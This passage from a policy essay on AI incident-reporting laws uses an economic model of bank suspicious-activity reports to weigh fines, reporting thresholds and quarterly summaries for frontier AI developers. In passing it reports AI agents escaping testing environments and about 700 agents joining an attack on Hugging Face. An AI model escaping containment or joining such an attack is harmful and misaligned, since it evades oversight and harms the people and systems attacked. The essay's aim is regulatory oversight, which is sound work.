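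The result depends heavily on how many harmless events developers report.

| Share of harmless events reported | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true | False reports per extra precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% | 3 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 14 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% | 28 |
| 100%, with every precursor also reported | 5 | 995 | 0.5% | 249 |

Compared with the 10% case, a developer that reports everything gives officials only half an additional precursor on average, but almost 900 more false reports.

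### How fines can make firms report everything

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built an economic model to explain why a bank might report transactions that it considers innocent. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, and it runs in five steps:

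1. The transaction is either money laundering or legal, and nobody knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a signal, strong or weak, that is usually right about whether the transaction is laundering.
3. The bank decides whether to report. Without monitoring, it has nothing to report.
4. The government sees whether there is a report and chooses how hard to investigate.
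5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Two assumptions matter most. The government learns only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. The bank also pays a fine for failing to report a criminal, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

A bank that sees a weak signal knows that the transaction is probably legal, but it cannot be sure. It does better to report anyway if

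(probability of laundering despite the weak signal) × (probability that the government finds out) × fine > cost of a report.

The 1,000 AI events fit this model if developers see a strong signal for 90% of precursors and 10% of harmless events. Of the 896 events with a weak signal, an average of 0.5 are precursors, which is about 0.056%. Suppose a report costs $1,000 and the state discovers one in five unreported precursors. A developer would then save money by reporting everything once the fine exceeds

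$1,000 / (0.056% × 20%) ≈ $9 million.

A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $500 per event, a developer that monitors events and reports only strong signals spends an average of about $604 per event, including the reports, to avoid a 0.09% chance of a fine. If the fine is less than about $670,000, the developer saves money by not monitoring.

On these numbers, the maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would encourage selective reporting, while the $10 million maximum in the 2025 RAISE text would lead developers to report everything. But the fine needed to make reporting everything worthwhile rises in proportion to the cost of a report. If lawyers and managers spend $10,000 on each report, the fine has to be about $90 million.

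Takáts also shows that no single fine works if monitoring is too expensive compared with reporting, because a fine high enough to make developers monitor would also make them report everything. In the example, this happens when monitoring an event costs more than about eight times as much as reporting it.

He calls this pattern an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls if tax rates rise too far. As fines rise, the government at first prosecutes more laundering, because banks identify the most suspicious transactions. Once fines are so high that banks report every transaction, it prosecutes no more than it would with no reports. Society is then worse off than it would be without fines, because the banks have paid for monitoring and paperwork.

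In Takáts's model, fines should fall as the potential harm increases, because a government that fears the harm more will investigate more, which already makes silence riskier for the bank. If a legislature believes AI could kill thousands of people and pays for more investigators, a smaller fine may therefore work better than the very large one it will be tempted to set.

### The evidence from bank reports

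Takáts compared his model with American data up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained of firms that filed reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". One false report concerned Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader.

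These trends fit the model but don't prove it. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and Takáts had to rely on rough estimates that the amount of laundering had stayed level.

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. About 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4%, included people under investigation in the five FBI programs the review lists, which cover subjects from terrorism to public corruption.

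But investigators do use suspicious activity reports. About one in ten of the cases that Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators opened in 2025 began with one. Officials searched FinCEN's data, which includes these and other financial reports, almost 64 million times. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

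Most bank reports seem to serve as an archive that investigators can search for a suspect's name years later. After a new kind of escape, an AI agency could likewise search old reports to check whether any developer had already seen something similar. This is a reason to keep reports that at first looked like false alarms. But if nobody reads a report until an investigator searches for it, the agency can't use it to warn anyone of an imminent attack.

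The best evidence against a simple version of the crying-wolf argument comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to estimate how inspections changed the quantity and quality of banks' reports. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This could be because an inspector can criticize a pointless report as well as a missing one, whereas the banks in Takáts's model are fined only for missing ones.

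### Hacked banks and data breaches

American bank regulators had to deal with over-reporting when they wrote the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). The rule requires a bank to notify its regulator of certain computer incidents within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The first draft covered any event that caused "actual or potential harm" to an information system, if the bank believed in good faith that the event could materially disrupt its business. Most commenters on these definitions called them too broad.

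The final rule requires actual harm to an information system or the data in it, so a near miss counts only if it causes such harm. The regulators also changed "could" disrupt the bank to "reasonably likely to" disrupt it, so that banks would not report every disruption they could imagine. But they refused to limit the rule to incidents that had already disrupted a bank, because they saw a substantial benefit in hearing about likely disruptions too. The rule therefore combines the two triggers by requiring actual harm to a computer system and at least a reasonable likelihood of disruption to the bank as a whole.

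This combination could filter AI reports too. If a thief copies a model's weights, they are no longer confidential, so something has clearly happened. But "reasonably likely" would be far too strict a test for catastrophe. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the probability of critical harm rose tenfold but was still only about 1%. A drafter would instead have to ask whether the theft materially increased that probability or made some smaller harm reasonably likely.

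The bank regulators encouraged banks to contact them when in doubt, and said they generally did not expect to take action against a bank that filed a notice by mistake. Judging by Takáts's model, this invites some over-reporting, which the regulators were apparently willing to accept.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a lower threshold. An organization must notify the authorities of a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high, and it must record every breach, including those it does not report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that organizations notify the authorities only of high-risk breaches, and within 96 hours. This would reduce the number of reports, but organizations would still have to report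 some breaches before anyone was harmed. Lawmakers can therefore respond to over-reporting by requiring stronger evidence of risk, without requiring harm.

### How many reports AI developers would send

Even an exact count of the incident reports California has received under SB 53 would be little help in estimating how many a broader AI law would produce. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but the state does not seem to have published a count. The first official figures may come in the annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must file with the legislature by 1 January 2027, a deadline listed in State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 exempts the incident reports themselves from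 the state's public records law, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. The number of reports is probably very small, since most events are not reportable until someone has been hurt.

About 335,000 firms and other filers send financial reports to FinCEN, while a handful of companies develop frontier models. One official spending four hours on each of the 104 reports in the invented example would finish in about ten weeks. FinCEN receives that many suspicious activity reports every 11 minutes.

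With so few companies, officials can also call the developer, ask how worried it is and read the logs. One of the main assumptions in Takáts's model, that officials learn only whether a report exists, then no longer holds. Even if a developer reports everything, its reports remain informative if it explains which ones matter.

Even a few developers could produce many events. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly drafted law could require a separate report for each. If automated monitoring finds 1,000 unusual events a day instead of 1,000 a year, the trigger in the example produces about 38,000 reports a year. Developers could also have their own models write the reports. Takáts warned that new technology could encourage over-reporting by making reports cheaper. If the cost of a report in the example falls from $1,000 to $10, a fine of about $90,000 is enough to make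 a developer report everything.

Under-reporting currently seems more likely than over-reporting, because developers have reasons to stay silent and the fines are small for companies of their size. That could change if a state combined much larger fines with a vague reporting trigger and a form that an AI model can fill in.

### When the total stops measuring harm

Dilution can occur even if officials have time to read every report. Suppose a state records 90 hazards and 10 harmful events in 2028, and 60 hazards and 20 harmful events in 2029. If it counts them all as incidents, its total falls from 100 to 80 even though harmful events doubled.

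The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard developers look for them. A company that installs better monitoring will find more attempted escapes and appear to have become less safe. A legislator who ranked developers by this number would penalize the most careful ones.

The word "incident" may also lose its force. Newsom's announcement in November mentioned "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments", according to Random Lengths News. Most of these escapes are probably not critical safety incidents under the state's own law. This looser usage is natural and does little damage in a speech, but if official statistics report that a developer had forty incidents last year, readers cannot tell whether forty people died or forty agents briefly reached the internet. They may assume the worst at first and ignore the figure later. Counting near misses could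 even reassure people, since participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment felt safer after reading about them.

A count limited to harm can also mislead, since it would show zero incidents for a year with forty escapes and no injuries. The dilution objection therefore supports publishing more than one number, but it is a weak reason not to collect hazard reports.

The AI Incident Database already separates incidents from issues. An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and an issue is a risk of harm that has not yet led to such an event. The database's editors proposed the issue category in 2022, after cases that didn't qualify as incidents had piled up in their review queue. They thought these cases still helped people understand where AI could do harm. By these definitions, the theft of model weights that nobody has used is an issue, while the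 attack on Hugging Face is an incident.

The editors also introduced "variants", which are further events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. They file these under the original incident instead of counting each one separately. A regulator could do the same with hundreds of similar escapes.

An agency could count near misses with incidents, as the database does, or with hazards, as the OECD does, provided it is consistent and publishes the number of harmful events separately. Publishing the amount of activity, such as hours of agent use, would also help, because ten escapes in a million hours are more worrying than ten in a billion.

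New York's office could publish a separate count of hazards without a change in the law. The New York State Senate's 2026 bill lets the office include in its annual report anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Because there are so few developers, the office would have to be careful that readers could not work out which company a number referred to.

### Lighter duties for evidence of risk

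A state can require less reporting when an event is only evidence of risk. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for brief reports on a wide range of events takes this approach, as do the GDPR's graded duties to record breaches, notify the authorities and tell the people affected.

Lighter reporting duties reduce the burden but can make reports less useful. A form with a date and one vague paragraph takes little effort to send and gives officials little information, and in Takáts's model both conditions encourage over-reporting, or "crying wolf". The fine for failing to file a light report should therefore be lower than the fine for concealing a death.

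Takáts proposes two other remedies. Regulators could exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines for some period, or they could charge a fee for each report. The fee would make banks take into account that each extra report makes all the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. A temporary exemption from fines might suit AI developers if it did not cover deliberate concealment. A fee probably would not suit them, because they already have reasons to stay silent and there are few reports to dilute.

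Requiring developers to rank their reports may be a better remedy. A company could still report every event, but it would have to name the three most serious each quarter, which would keep it from treating them all as equally urgent. Officials could later compare the ranking with what the company's staff had said at the time.

Urgent cases can have a separate channel. FinCEN, which receives millions of routine reports, also runs a Rapid Response Program to recover money stolen through online fraud. In 2025 the program handled 392 referrals, and its partners froze $182 million of the $363 million that victims had reported lost. Those cases all involve harm that has already happened, but an urgent channel for AI should also cover some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as thefts of model weights.

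### Quarterly summaries

Reporting on a fixed schedule directly limits the number of reports. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, five large developers would normally send each state a total of 20 summaries of their internal risk assessments a year, no matter how many odd events they noticed. Cal OES already accepts these summaries separately from incident reports on its portal, so California could count each type on its own.

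A summary also lets a developer express doubt. The developer can say that it considers an event 10% likely to be serious, or describe five similar events that each seemed trivial on their own. Under an incident rule, it must decide whether each event meets the threshold.

The summaries cover assessments of internal use, so a developer need not mention a criminal's misuse of its public product or an event it never assessed. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule for the summaries in writing, while in New York the office must agree to it.

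A developer could also bury an alarming event in the middle of a long summary. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition should discourage outright lies, but it would be hard to enforce against a summary that mentions every event but emphasizes the wrong ones.

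Even a frank summary helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The New York State Senate's text requires the office to limit access to authorized staff, but the office can share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict such sharing, because a surprising finding about deception or AI research may matter most to federal national security officials.

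Timing also matters. If OpenAI had promptly sent California a summary covering April to June 2026, it could have arrived a few days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it would have served as a warning only if someone had already assessed what the agents were doing.
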